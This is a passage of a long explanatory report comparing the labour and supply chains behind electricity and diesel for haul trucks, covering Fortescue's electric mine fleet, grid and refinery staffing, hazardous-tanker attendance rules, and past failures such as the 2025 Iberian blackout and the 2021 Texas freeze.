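| **High-voltage lines** | More than 480 km built | More than 620 km |
| **Electric excavators** | 16 in May | About half the fleet by the end of 2026 |
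| **Battery haul trucks** | One | 10 by mid-2027, more than 300 by 2030 |

The planned supply is large enough for the trucks. Each truck's 580,000 litres of diesel a year corresponds to about 8 MWh of electricity a day, by the method used for Yimin. The Driven's *Fortescue fits out first 240 tonne electric haul truck* gives the battery's capacity as 2.6 MWh, so each truck needs about three full charges a day. Three hundred trucks would use 2.4 GWh a day. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, 1.4 GW of solar panels would produce about 8.4 GWh a day, but this also has to power excavators, processing plants and other equipment.

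Fast charging strains the grid because peak demand can be well above the daily average. Fortescue's 6 MW charger fills a truck built by the German manufacturer Liebherr in about half an hour. A fleet of 300 trucks would average about 100 MW but could draw 300 MW if 50 of them charged at once. The 650 MWh battery at the Cloudbreak mine can deliver only 74 MW, enough for 12 chargers at full power. *Liebherr reveals zero emissions, autonomous T 264 haul truck* describes software that assigns trucks to chargers, which could spread the load.

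The mines will give up fossil fuel gradually. Fortescue aims to run its mining equipment without it for 24 hours at a time by late 2027. That target implies that the mines will still need gas or diesel on other days, so they will depend on outside fuel for part of their energy until the system is complete.

Dino Otranto, who runs Fortescue's metals business, told the Australian news agency AAP that one reason to replace diesel was "sovereignty of (energy) supply". Diesel prices had risen after conflict in the Middle East. A mine with its own solar and wind power can keep operating during a fuel shortage, but it still has to import panels, batteries, turbines and trucks, which come largely from China and Germany.

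### Are Fortescue's electric trucks driverless?

Fortescue ordered 475 electric machines from Liebherr in 2024, including 360 battery trucks that were to be driverless, according to Equipment World's *Liebherr Unveils its First Autonomous, Electric T 264 Dump Truck*. Heavy Equipment Guide reported that the companies expected to finish validating the driverless electric truck in early 2026.

The Queenslander's account of the Eliwana launch does not describe the truck as driverless, however, and Otranto praised electric machines there as "easier to drive". Fortescue has driverless trucks elsewhere. Caterpillar (2026), the American equipment maker, lists a renewed agreement to run its driverless haulage system at three Fortescue operations. Those trucks almost certainly burn diesel, because Caterpillar has only seven of its new battery trucks on test worldwide. Fortescue now has one electric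 truck, but it has yet to show that it can run electric trucks without drivers in production.

The charger may be ready for a driverless truck sooner. Liebherr and Fortescue planned both a manual and a robotic version. In October, Parkinson (2026) reported in *Fortescue adapts car welding robots for its 6 MW electric truck chargers* that Fortescue was adapting industrial robots to charge the trucks. These robots already weld car bodies precisely. At a mine, they would have to work in heat and dust on a 14-metre truck that may not stop in exactly the same place each time.

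Even with driverless trucks and robotic chargers, the private grid would create work that a mine buying diesel doesn't have. The solar farm at Turner River alone will have more than a million panels, and line crews will have to maintain more than 620 km of high-voltage lines in a region with cyclones. Someone also has to keep generation and demand in balance, which a public grid company would otherwise do. Fortescue would depend less on tanker drivers and refinery workers and more on its own electricians.

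### Two test trucks at Jimblebar

Most mining companies in the Pilbara are at a much earlier stage. BHP and Rio Tinto, two of the world's largest miners, are testing two of Caterpillar's battery trucks at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. By June 2026, after three months of tests, the trucks had worked for more than 100 hours and completed more than 200 laps. If the 100 hours is their combined total, that is between 2 and 3 percent of the more than 4,000 hours two trucks would log running day and night for three months.

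Caterpillar does not mention driverless operation in the trial. The next phase will test charging while the trucks are moving. Fortescue has chosen large batteries and fixed chargers instead, although its supplier can fit trucks with an arm that collects current from overhead wires. Miners also reroute haul roads as they dig, so equipment along the roads has to be moved.

The trial gives some indication of how quickly Yimin's results might spread. BHP and Rio Tinto have plenty of money and long experience with driverless diesel trucks, but in mid-2026 they were still gathering basic data on batteries. Their trucks are also far larger than Yimin's, so each needs a bigger battery and a more powerful charger.

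### A port with wind turbines

Container ports have the same advantages as mines, on much less land. The best-known example is the Section C terminal at Tianjin, on China's northern coast, which opened in October 2021. Driverless electric carriers move containers between the ships and the storage yard and drive themselves to automatic chargers. Wind turbines and solar panels on site supply electricity, and the operator promotes the terminal as a zero-carbon port.

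As at Yimin, such a claim can be true over a year without being true every hour. Cranes need a lot of power whenever a ship is in port, even on a calm night. A terminal with a grid connection can import electricity then and export its surplus on windy days. Without the connection, it would need enough storage to cover the worst combination of weather and ship arrivals, or some ships would have to wait.

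The carriers also do only part of a terminal's work. People usually still secure and release the containers on the ships, supervise the cranes from a control room and repair the equipment. A terminal that generated all its own power could still stop within a shift if these workers stayed at home.

### What changes on a public road

Huaneng owns the Yimin mine, its coal and the power station, and runs every truck that uses the swap stations, so it could choose one battery design and put the stations wherever the trucks pass most often. A road carrier usually owns only its trucks and perhaps a terminal. It has to buy power from a utility at each end of the route and shares chargers with trucks of other makes at any stop in between.

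A battery the size of those used at Yimin would get a highway truck from Dallas to Houston, so distance is a smaller problem than it might seem. But at a mine, every truck passes the same few stations many times a day, so a handful of machines and one repair crew can serve the whole fleet. A carrier with ten routes might need stations in a dozen cities, and they would sit idle for longer between trucks.

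A technician at Yimin can also drive to a broken-down truck in minutes, while a highway truck might stop 100 miles from its terminal. A mine truck that blocks a road delays only its own company's trucks. A truck stopped on a highway endangers other drivers, so the police or a towing company may have to deal with it before the carrier's staff arrive.

Yimin's trucks would not suit American highways. They are 4.3 metres wide, while a highway lane is about 3.7. In heavy snow or darkness, their sensors can detect obstacles up to 40 metres away. A truck covers that distance in almost three seconds at 50 km/h, but in less than a second and a half at 65 mph, which is far too little time for a loaded truck to stop.

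Yimin's software also relies on a private mobile network with coverage zones 500 to 600 metres wide. Covering the road from Dallas to Houston this way would take roughly 600 to 700 zones. Highway trucks do more of the driving computation on board, so they depend less on such a network, but they also can't count on a central system to control where every vehicle parks and when it charges.

Some road freight is similar enough to mine haulage to use the same methods. On its private roads in the Permian Basin, Atlas could copy much of what the Yimin mine does if it used battery trucks and built a swap station beside its sand conveyor, although the wells at the other end of the route keep changing.

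## Staffing records and unattended plants: the people behind electricity and diesel

Even with battery trucks and a swap station, Atlas would probably buy its electricity from the public grid, which takes many people to run. In the United States, about 43,700 people operate power plants or direct the flow of power, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. The bureau's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* counts another 127,400 people, almost three times as many, who build and repair the lines.

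| Job | People employed | Projected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-plant operators, except nuclear** | 29,800 in 2025 | −5% |
| **Nuclear reactor operators** | 5,200 in 2025 | −6% |
| **Dispatchers, who direct power across the grid** | 8,600 in 2025 | +1% |
| **Line workers** | 127,400 in 2024 | +7% |

The bureau expects better control rooms to let fewer people run each plant. But it expects demand for line workers to grow, partly because electric vehicles need new grid connections. WageDex's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Salary* (2026) gives a newer count of 131,070 line workers for May 2025, from a bureau survey that excludes the self-employed.

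### What people do that the controls don't

When a large power plant fails, generation falls short of demand and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. Automatic governors at other plants detect the drop and open fuel or water valves within seconds. If a tree touches a power line, a relay detects the surge of current and a circuit breaker cuts off the line in about a tenth of a second, faster than any person could react.

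People take over after the first few minutes. The grid now has less spare capacity, so a second fault could overload another line and start a chain of failures. Dispatchers call up reserve plants and route power around the damage. They also write switching orders, which list the breakers and switches to open, in sequence, so that a crew can work safely on a dead line. The bureau thinks software could take over some of the rerouting. A grid without repair crews would need fewer switching orders, since many exist only to protect those crews, but nobody would repair its damaged lines.

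Plant operators start and stop the machinery, adjust its output and walk around the site looking for trouble. In freezing weather, operators at the Salem Harbor gas plant run an automatic test at least once a shift, according to CCJ's *Salem Harbor*. The test opens and closes valves, starts the critical pumps and raises an alarm if anything fails to respond. It finds problems such as a stuck valve faster than a person walking around the site would, but an operator still has to fix them before they stop the plant from starting.

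Line crews do the heaviest work. They find faults from remote monitoring, aerial inspections and customers' reports, then test equipment on site to identify the cause. They often work from a bucket truck but sometimes have to climb the pole or tower. After a storm, they may travel long distances and work long hours for several days in a row.

### Jobs per plant and per megawatt-hour

Solar farms have few staff compared with other power plants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article *Plug into employment trends in electric power generation* (Mersol, 2026) divides private employment in 2025 by the number of workplaces. The result is 192 jobs per workplace for nuclear power, 39 for fossil fuels, 17 for wind, 12 for hydroelectric power and 6 for solar.

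Most of that difference comes from the size of the sites. American solar farms employed about 17,100 people in 2025 and generated roughly 300 million MWh, or 57 jobs per million MWh. Fossil-fuel plants employed about 74,000 and generated around 2.5 billion MWh, or 30 jobs per million. By this rough measure, solar needs nearly twice as many people for the same electricity. But the fossil-fuel figure leaves out everyone who mines coal or drills for gas, and some of the solar workers may be developing new farms rather than running existing ones.

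The 50 electric trucks in the earlier example use 100 MWh a day, or 36,500 MWh a year. At these ratios, supplying their electricity would take about two solar workers or one worker at a fossil-fuel plant. If the trucks charged from the grid, they would also account for about one line worker. These numbers are far smaller than the seven mechanics the trucks might need. The grid's workforce is large because the country uses so much electricity.

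Building solar farms takes more labor than running them. Mersol cites a Department of Energy finding that 49 percent of jobs at businesses working with solar power in 2024 were in construction and only 4 percent in utilities.

### How long a power plant could run with nobody there

The running times below are estimates based on how each kind of plant works, because utilities don't let large plants run unattended until they fail. They apply to a plant that is in good condition when the last person leaves and gets no remote help afterward.

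| Plant | Estimated run | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coal** | Hours to two days | The bunkers that feed the boiler run empty, or ash builds up |
| **Gas** | Days to a few weeks | A fault shuts down the turbine, or the pipeline loses pressure |
| **Nuclear** | Days to a few weeks | A minor fault triggers an automatic shutdown |
| **Hydroelectric** | Weeks to a year | Debris blocks the intake, or a bearing or gate fails |
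| **Wind** | Months, with falling output | Turbines develop faults one after another |
| **Solar** | Years, with falling output | Inverters fail, dirt builds up and plants shade the panels |

Coal plants are the hardest to run unattended because coal is a solid. Workers push it from the stockpile onto conveyors with bulldozers, clear blockages and remove the ash. The plant's bunkers typically hold a day's coal or less, even when the pile outside would last two months. Gas arrives by pipeline, so nobody at the plant has to handle it.

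A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for 18 to 24 months, but it would be very unlikely to run that long without staff. Its safety systems shut it down when a pump fails or the grid connection drops, and only operators can restart it. The fuel continues to give off heat after the shutdown. If the plant has also lost its grid connection, diesel generators have to power the cooling pumps. They usually have about a week's fuel on site, so an abandoned reactor would become dangerous.

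Wind and solar farms last longer without staff partly because they consist of many small units. Suppose a generator develops a fault that needs a person to fix it once every 60 days on average, at random. Its chance of running for *t* days without such a fault is e^(−*t*/60), or 61 percent for 30 days and 5 percent for 180. A gas plant with one such turbine would probably stop within six months. A wind farm with 100 equally unreliable turbines would lose output at the same average rate, but gradually, with about 61 turbines still running after 30 days and five after 180.

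Repairs make a plant look more reliable than its parts are. GVEA's *Power supply* reports that faults put the Alaskan utility's North Pole plant out of action for 1.9 percent of the time in 2022, which would be about a week for a plant that ran all year. The utility credits its skilled workforce for the low figure. The same year, employees overhauled the gear that slows one turbine from 5,100 to 3,600 revolutions a minute. Two of the utility's five 50,000-gallon diesel tanks also needed internal inspection and repair. Without anyone to fix the faults, the first serious one could have shut the North Pole plant down for the rest of the year.

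Most solar and wind farms also depend on the grid to set the voltage and frequency that their electronics follow. If the grid goes down, they switch off, even on a sunny or windy day. To use the solar farm's long running time, a depot would need a microgrid with a battery inverter that can set the voltage and frequency itself.

### The hands behind a gallon of diesel

The diesel chain has more stages, and people do routine work at nearly all of them. The times in this table are also estimates.

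| Stage | Routine work | Estimated run without people |
|---|---|---|
| **Shale oil wells** | A worker drives from well to well, checking pumps and tanks | Days to months |
| **Pipelines** | Controllers in a distant room start pumps and direct batches of fuel | Hours to days |
| **Refineries** | Operators watch the controls and tour the equipment day and night | Hours to days |
| **Tank farms** | A small staff checks tanks and fuel quality | Days to weeks, until the tanks run low |
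| **Tanker trucks** | A driver loads, drives and unloads | None |

An oil well can pump for weeks with nobody nearby if a pipeline carries its oil away. A well that fills its own tanks has to stop when they are full, which may take just a few days if no truck comes. Eventually a pump or rod breaks underground, and a crew with a small rig has to pull it out.

Controllers already run long stretches of pipeline from one room, and most pump stations have no permanent staff. Different fuels follow one another through the same pipe, so a person or a control system has to divert each batch into the right tank as it arrives. Crews also send cleaning and inspection devices through the pipe and dig up corroded sections.

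A refinery is the hardest stage to leave unattended. Its furnaces, columns and reactors feed one another, so a fault in one soon affects the rest. Operators outside the control room take samples, drain water, switch to spare pumps and listen for failing bearings. If they all left, the automatic safety systems would probably shut the units down safely but couldn't restart them.

Tanker drivers do much of the work at tank farms, and many sites let them load their own trucks at any hour with an access card. The AFPM figure of 22 million tanker trips a year implies about 26,000 drivers, if each makes three or four deliveries a day and works 240 days a year. That is nearly as many people as operate all the country's non-nuclear power plants. In Britain, a shortage of tanker drivers contributed to empty filling stations in 2021.

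### Refinery turnarounds

A refinery has to shut down periodically and open up its main equipment because hot oil corrodes steel and leaves hard deposits of carbon, and catalysts lose their strength. A major unit typically runs for three to six years between these shutdowns, called turnarounds, which each take several weeks. Planning starts a year or more ahead because some replacement parts take that long to make.

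Operators first cool the unit, drain it and flush out flammable vapor with steam or nitrogen. Workers then bolt steel plates into the pipes so nothing can leak in from equipment that is still running. Crews open the vessels, clean them and measure wall thickness with ultrasound. They replace worn trays, tubes, valves and catalyst, and welders repair cracks. Finally, crews remove the plates, test for leaks and restart the unit in stages.

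A refinery's permanent staff is too small for a turnaround, so the refinery hires contractors, often more than a thousand for a large one. They include welders, pipefitters, scaffolders, crane operators and inspectors, and many travel from one refinery to the next.

Refinery turnarounds take little labor per gallon. Suppose a refinery processes 200,000 barrels of crude a day and has one turnaround every five years, with 2,000 contractors working ten hours a day for 40 days. That is 800,000 hours of work, spread over about 15 billion gallons. The 50 diesel trucks burn 13 million gallons in five years, so their share is roughly 680 hours, or 136 a year. A tanker driver who spent three hours on each of the fleet's 326 yearly deliveries would work about 980 hours a year.

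During a refinery turnaround, somebody has to open the same vessels and weld the same pipes whether the refinery supplies 50 trucks or 50,000. A group of machines making its own diesel would need robots for dozens of skilled trades, even if those robots sat idle for most of the five years between turnarounds. The group could build a much smaller refinery with simpler equipment, but that equipment would still corrode and clog.

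### Whether someone has to stand by the tanker

In the United States, *§177.834 General requirements* (2026) requires a qualified person to attend a tanker of hazardous liquid throughout loading, and normally throughout unloading. The rule comes from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal agency responsible for the safe transport of dangerous goods.

An attendant usually monitors a tanker by staying alert within 25 feet of it. The rule is looser for unloading combustible liquids, which normally include diesel. The attendant may stand up to 150 feet from the truck but must stay within 25 feet of the hose and look at both the truck and the receiving tank at least every five minutes, according to eCFR's *§ 177.837 Class 3 (flammable liquid) materials* (2026).

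A carrier can also use hoses that stop the flow at both ends within one second if they break or come loose. Someone still has to inspect the hose before each use and check the operation in person at least once an hour.

Another option lets the attendant watch from a remote control station. Cameras must show every valve and hose, or sensors must detect problems at least as well as a person. The attendant must be able to close the valves remotely, and the transfer must stop at once if the cameras or sensors fail. Industry groups had been asking for something like this in 1992. That year RSPA, PHMSA's predecessor, described the attendant as "usually the driver".

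Remote attendance still requires people on or near the site. A qualified person has to inspect each truck after loading and before it leaves, and if the remote system fails, someone must immediately take over beside the tanker. The attendance wording was already the same in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 177.834 General requirements* (2021).

The rule leaves some room for a driverless truck. The carrier no longer has to attend unloading once it has completed the delivery, left the tank on the customer's premises and driven the tractor away. PHMSA confirms in a letter that the carrier doesn't regain this duty if its driver returns later to unload, and explains in another that the attendance rule doesn't apply when a shipper fills a tank before the carrier arrives.

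Together, these readings suggest a way to deliver diesel without a driver. The tank farm's staff would fill a trailer and close its valves. A driverless tractor with nobody aboard would haul it to the terminal, drop it and leave, and the customer's staff would unload it. The customer would need enough trailers to leave one at the terminal while others were on the road. Local fire rules could add requirements.

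Regulators have not yet decided whether driverless trucks should carry hazardous loads. In December 2025, PHMSA asked the public in *Hazardous Materials* (2025) how its rules, including those on loading and unloading, should change for automated transport. The agency that regulates trucking companies is considering whether to restrict or prohibit hazardous loads on fully automated trucks. Tank Transport's *Driverless Hazmat Trucking* (2026) stresses that the notice neither approves nor bans them.

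Little suggests that a driverless tanker trial prompted the notice. By November 2025, PHMSA had received only two requests for special permits for automated transport, both for drones carrying consumer goods. National Tank Truck Carriers, an industry group, had earlier recommended applying the same safety standards to human and automated drivers. The firefighters' union opposed automated transport of any load dangerous enough to need warning placards under federal rules. The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of transport unions, also objected in *TTD Cautions PHMSA Against Use of Automated Systems for Hazmat Transportation* (2026).

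### Where fewer people already suffice

Electricity generation has needed fewer people over the long run. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private power plants employed 197,500 people in January 2000 and 161,100 in December 2025, while the country's electricity output grew. The decline stopped in 2020, and employment has since risen by about 20,000 because solar and wind companies have been hiring.

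Hydroelectric plants and substations have gone furthest toward running without staff on site. Utilities have operated many of them remotely for decades. Operators in a distant control room open gates and breakers over a data link. This saves a great deal of labor, but a crew still has to drive out when something fails.

Whitby Esk Energy's *Back Online!* (2023) reports that the owners of a small British plant expected a turbine repair to take two days on site and ten days of downtime. It took five days on site and two weeks of downtime. The barriers that hold back the water during repairs leaked, and the crew had trouble reaching the parts they needed to lift. A robot designed for the planned two-day job would also have had to deal with the leaks and the poor access.

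In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The system used reinforcement learning to set valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand, and it kept the product within its quality limits. It controlled only one column, and the plant kept its staff. The result is relevant to diesel because distillation is the first main step in a refinery. But 35 days is about 2 percent of a five-year gap between turnarounds, and the system did none of the cleaning or welding that turnarounds involve.

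Grid operators are testing automation for one of their most difficult jobs, restarting a network after a total blackout. In Britain, GE built a prototype controller that coordinates small local generators during a restart. GE Digital's *DRZC Factory Acceptance Testing* (2022) reports that the prototype passed its tests, in which the real controller ran against a simulated network. *Distributed ReStart*, from Britain's electricity system operator NESO, describes a live trial in June 2023 that used local generators to form a power island, a section of network that works while cut off from the main grid. People planned and supervised this engineering exercise, but a working controller could shorten the job and reduce the number of decisions that operators have to make under pressure.

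Robots are starting to do some of the physical work on solar farms. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced a robot called Maximo that lifts heavy panels into place, with a crew working alongside it. In dry regions, cleaning robots travel along the rows and brush off dust without water. Robots suit this work because the same task repeats thousands of times. Replacing a burned-out inverter or tracing a damaged underground cable is far less repetitive, and few machines exist for it.

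### Nine months alone at Halley

Halley VI, a British research station on a floating ice shelf in Antarctica, has gone further than most sites in running without people. The British Antarctic Survey stopped leaving staff there over the winter because of cracks in the ice, according to ENN's *Engineers automate science from remote Antarctic station*. By 2019 the station was in its third winter shutdown, as the BBC's *UK's Halley Antarctic base in third winter shutdown* reported. The survey wanted to keep measuring weather, ozone and solar activity, so it needed a power source that could run for nine months without a visit.

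Renewable power was a poor fit because, according to CIBSE Journal's *Life support*, Halley has 105 days of darkness a year and wind turbines need storage that has to be replaced often. The engineers chose a small gas turbine that burns kerosene and drives a generator. Live Science's *'Ghost Base' Perched on a Growing Ice Chasm in Antarctica* reports that they switched it on in February 2019 and planned to run it until November. It would supply up to 13 kW and use about 40,000 litres of fuel.

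At full output, the turbine would produce 312 kWh a day, enough for nearly four busy robotaxis. Over nine months it would produce about 84 MWh, less than the 50 electric trucks use in a day. Kerosene holds around 9.7 kWh of heat per litre, so the turbine would turn at most 22 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. At that efficiency, running the trucks for nine months would take close to 13 million litres of kerosene.

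British Antarctic Survey's *Engineers successfully automate science from remote Antarctic station* compares the design to a satellite's, with several backup components. Mike Rose, the head of engineering, said the main challenges were supplying fuel continuously and keeping the temperature stable inside the turbine's housing. Outside, it can be as cold as −56 °C. Because nobody would be there to repair the turbine, the survey tested it before sending it south, using equipment that simulates the station's electrical demand, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Crestchic loadbanks test power systems*.

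After the staff left, engineers in Cambridge could check the turbine by webcam every day, according to Refractor's *Automated Antarctic station works on through the winter darkness*. ScienceAlert reported that the turbine had run for 136 days, about half the planned time. The instruments were sending a gigabyte of data to Britain every day.

The Halley VI research station still depends on its summer crew. Staff have returned to work on its automation every year since the project began in 2017. During the 2021–22 season, they replaced the turbine's automatic fueling system with a more advanced one that gives the British Antarctic Survey more remote control. They also fitted better sensors to the fuel tanks, partly to make sure there were no leaks, and installed new scientific instruments. MercoPress' *Automation in place at BAS Halley VI Research Station* (2022) reports that they left in late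 February and were not due back until November.

At Halley, machines handle operation for most of the year, while people maintain and replace equipment and bring in the fuel. The survey chose a nine-month target because the station stands empty for that long, so the target doesn't show how long the turbine could last. A second winter without a visit would double both the fuel needed and the running time on the same parts.

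At first, the survey thought Halley was unlikely to become a summer-only station permanently, because there would always be advantages to having people there, it told the BBC in *'Jet in a box' powers remote Halley Antarctic base*. But in May 2026, British Antarctic Survey's *From tsunamis to sheathbills* named three stations where teams were staying for the winter, and Halley was not one of them.

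### Which chain needs fewer hands

Supplying electricity takes fewer workers than supplying diesel, especially if the vehicles charge from their own solar farm. This comparison assumes a machine handles the plug or nozzle. The remaining work falls into three groups.

| | Own solar farm and batteries | Public grid | Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating** | Almost none | Plant operators, dispatchers, fuel handling at coal plants | Well checks, refinery tours, loading and unloading tankers |
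| **Maintaining** | Cleaning, cutting plants back, electrical repairs | Line repairs, plant overhauls | Well repairs, pipeline digs, turnarounds |
| **Replacing** | Inverters, batteries, panels | Transformers, turbines, poles and cables | New wells, catalysts, refinery vessels, tankers |

The gap is widest in daily operation. Over 30 days, the 50 diesel trucks need about 27 tanker loads. Each load requires a hose connection at both ends, for a total of about 54, not counting those needed to fuel the trucks. The solar farm needs no hose connections. On the grid, people still have to watch the system and repair the lines, but nobody makes a separate delivery to the depot.

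Maintenance is harder to avoid. A 28 MW solar farm might have 100 inverters of 280 kW each. If each lasts 12 years on average, about eight fail every year once the farm has been running for a while, and each failure removes 1 percent of the farm's capacity. Without repairs, capacity would fall to about 92 percent after one year and 85 percent after two. The earlier calculation sized the array to just meet the trucks' needs in a mild winter, so the array would fall short in its first winter without an electrician.

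An operator could prepare for this by installing 20 percent more panels and inverters. The farm would then still meet its original target after two years of these failures, as long as the batteries and switchgear kept working. The diesel operator has no equally simple way to go without repairs. Bigger tanks would cover a longer gap in deliveries, but the refinery would still need its turnaround.

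## Past failures: what happened when power or fuel stopped arriving

Storms, blackouts and shortages of tanker drivers come with little or no warning, unlike planned maintenance shutdowns, which refineries can usually postpone for a few months. Several such events since 2012, along with the fuel disruption of 2026, show how quickly transport suffers when it loses part of its energy supply, and who restores that supply.

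In every case people soon began restoring the supply, so these events can show how fast a failure spreads but not how long vehicles would keep running if nobody repaired anything. People also affected how fast the failures spread. Texas grid operators prevented a total collapse by cutting off customers, and British motorists emptied filling stations that would have lasted longer at normal sales.

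| Event | What went missing | When transport felt it | When supply was mostly back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurricane Sandy, 2012** | Power at filling stations, tank farms and refineries | Within a day or two | After about two weeks |
| **Texas, February 2021** | Up to half of the generation needed at peak | Ice had already stopped much of the traffic | After up to four days |
| **Colonial Pipeline, May 2021** | The East Coast's main fuel pipeline | Within three or four days | After about two weeks |
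| **Britain, September 2021** | Tanker drivers | Within a day or two | After two to three weeks |
| **Spain and Portugal, April 2025** | All grid power | Within seconds, on electric railways | After 18 hours |
| **Iran war, 2026** | Oil shipments from the Persian Gulf | As a rise in prices | Still uncertain in December |

### How Spain and Portugal lost their power

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. An expert panel found many interacting causes, with voltage the central problem, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

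Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called *reactive power*, flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing any work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators can absorb it. Spain's lines were lightly loaded that day. Its solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and several conventional plants absorbed less than the grid operator expected.

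When a generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose, and more generators switched off to prevent damage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the sequence from a loss of 355 MW in Granada at 12:32:57 to a loss of 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later and another 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. The whole system had shut down by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss.

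Operators could not stop the voltage rise in time because they had to connect the coils that absorb reactive power by hand, and about 42 percent of Spain's coil capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. The automatic defences were fast enough, but they were designed to correct a shortage of generation, not high voltage. They cut off customers, which reduced the load on the lines and may have raised the voltage further, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). The panel recommends automatic voltage control that can react in time.

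### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A *black start*, which restarts a grid without outside electricity, therefore begins with the few plants that can start without power from the grid. These are usually hydroelectric, because a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates and start the turbine.

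Operators use the first plant to energize a line, connect a block of customers and power the pumps of a gas plant. This creates a power island. If they connect too much demand at once, the frequency falls and the island collapses. Once two islands are stable, operators match their frequency and timing, then join them.

Spain also had neighbours with working grids. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that a line from France was live again after 11 minutes and one from Morocco after half an hour. At 1:07 p.m., the first customers, near the French border, got back 31 MW, about 0.1 percent of the country's demand before the collapse. The first fuel-burning plant joined the grid at 3:14 p.m., and 31 such plants were running by 3:09 the next morning.

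Much of the plan failed on the first attempt. Several plants that were required to start without outside power couldn't do so reliably and had to wait for power from elsewhere. The Moroccan connection tripped at 2:34 p.m., and operators had to restart the southern island. Remote control didn't work at some local substations, so the distribution companies sent crews to switch them by hand. Some control rooms also had trouble reaching the crews and each other by phone.

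Half of Spain's electricity demand was back between 10:30 and 11:30 p.m. Red Eléctrica, the national grid operator, had energized every transmission substation by 4 a.m. and restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7 a.m. (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain* names the two plants Portugal relied on at first to restore power, the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and the Castelo de Bode plant. They started at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. Spanish time, after failed attempts. Spain began sending power across the border at 6:36 p.m., which sped up the restoration, and Portugal's transmission grid was complete again shortly after midnight.

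Diesel generators at the nuclear plants started automatically and powered the safety systems. One at the Trillo plant failed, and a spare took over. Outside power took 5 to 15 hours to return for good, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. Trillo got a power line back at 2:03 p.m. but lost it four times before 8:28 p.m.

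CSN found that operators often had to repeat their switching because their procedures assumed a local failure, with the rest of the grid still working. Three plants had trouble locating relief staff, though no post went unfilled. GE's prototype restart controller might have sped up some decisions, but staff would still have had to drive to substations to work switches by hand.

### What kept moving in Spain

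Electric trains stopped almost at once because they draw power from overhead wires and most carry no useful energy storage. By that night, rescuers had helped about 35,000 passengers from more than 100 trains, and passengers on 11 trains in remote places were still waiting for help, according to La Moncloa's *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión* (2025), a transcript from the prime minister's office. Energy Connects' *Crippling Power Outage in Spain Likely Caused by Generation Loss* (2025) reported that urban trains in Barcelona were still suspended the next morning, when the grid was back to normal.

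The prime minister reported no serious problems on the roads apart from traffic jams. Ports also kept working, since most have generators with their own fuel, according to 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). However, the customs system at Algeciras failed. Many diesel trucks would have had enough fuel in their tanks to outlast the blackout.

A robotaxi would have kept running longer than the trains but not as long as the trucks. A busy car using 81 kWh a day, with a 90 kWh battery half full at 12:33 p.m., would have had enough charge for roughly 13 hours of normal work. By then more than half of electricity demand had been restored, and some depots could have charged cars again. The cars would probably have lost bookings and remote help sooner, because mobile masts lost power during the afternoon.

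The power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected a working robotaxi fleet, but it is unclear whether the depots could still charge cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that it brought its cars back to depots in waves. The cars needed passable roads to return, but not working chargers. About 30 percent of the city lost power, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, so Waymo may have had working chargers at only some of its sites.

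### Texas, where gas and electricity failed together

In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at power plants and gas wells across Texas. An average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was out of action for more than two days, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's joint inquiry report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That was nearly half of the state's record winter demand.

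Grid operators cut off customers to keep the rest of the system running. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that the cuts reached about 23,400 MW across several grid regions, including 20,000 MW in Texas. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

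Many gas plants couldn't get enough fuel at high enough pressure, which was the second-largest cause of the outages. The forced power cuts deepened the shortage by helping to shut down some of the wells that supplied the gas, NBC DFW reported.

A simple calculation shows how such a loop magnifies a failure. Suppose ice alone removes 20 percent of generation. If each 10 percent cut in electricity stops 5 percent of gas production, and each 10 percent loss of gas stops 4 percent of generation, every round of losses is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times the size of the previous one. The total is:

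20% × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25%

If each round were 0.6 times the size of the previous one, the total would be 50 percent. These figures are illustrative, since the real links in Texas varied from hour to hour. If utilities keep the power on at gas wells and compressors, the factor falls to zero and the loss stays at 20 percent. The federal inquiry recommended protecting gas suppliers from forced power cuts.

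### Fuel in the ground and no power to pump it

Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey on October 29, 2012, and more than 8 million homes and businesses in the eastern United States lost power. Many filling stations had no electricity to pump the fuel in their underground tanks. Others had power but ran out of fuel because flooding and blackouts had shut two New Jersey refineries and many tank farms around New York Harbor.

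Four days after the storm, a survey by the federal Energy Information Administration found that about two-thirds of filling stations in the New York area had no petrol for sale. New Jersey began rationing the next day, letting drivers with odd-numbered plates buy fuel only on odd dates, and New York City followed a week after the survey.

Pumping the stranded fuel would have taken very little electricity. A motor of about one kilowatt can pump 30 gallons of diesel a minute. A truck terminal might need 10 kW for its pumps, lights and controls, or 240 kWh a day. A small generator would burn around 20 gallons a day to produce that. A terminal for the 50 diesel trucks in the earlier example could easily spare this much fuel.

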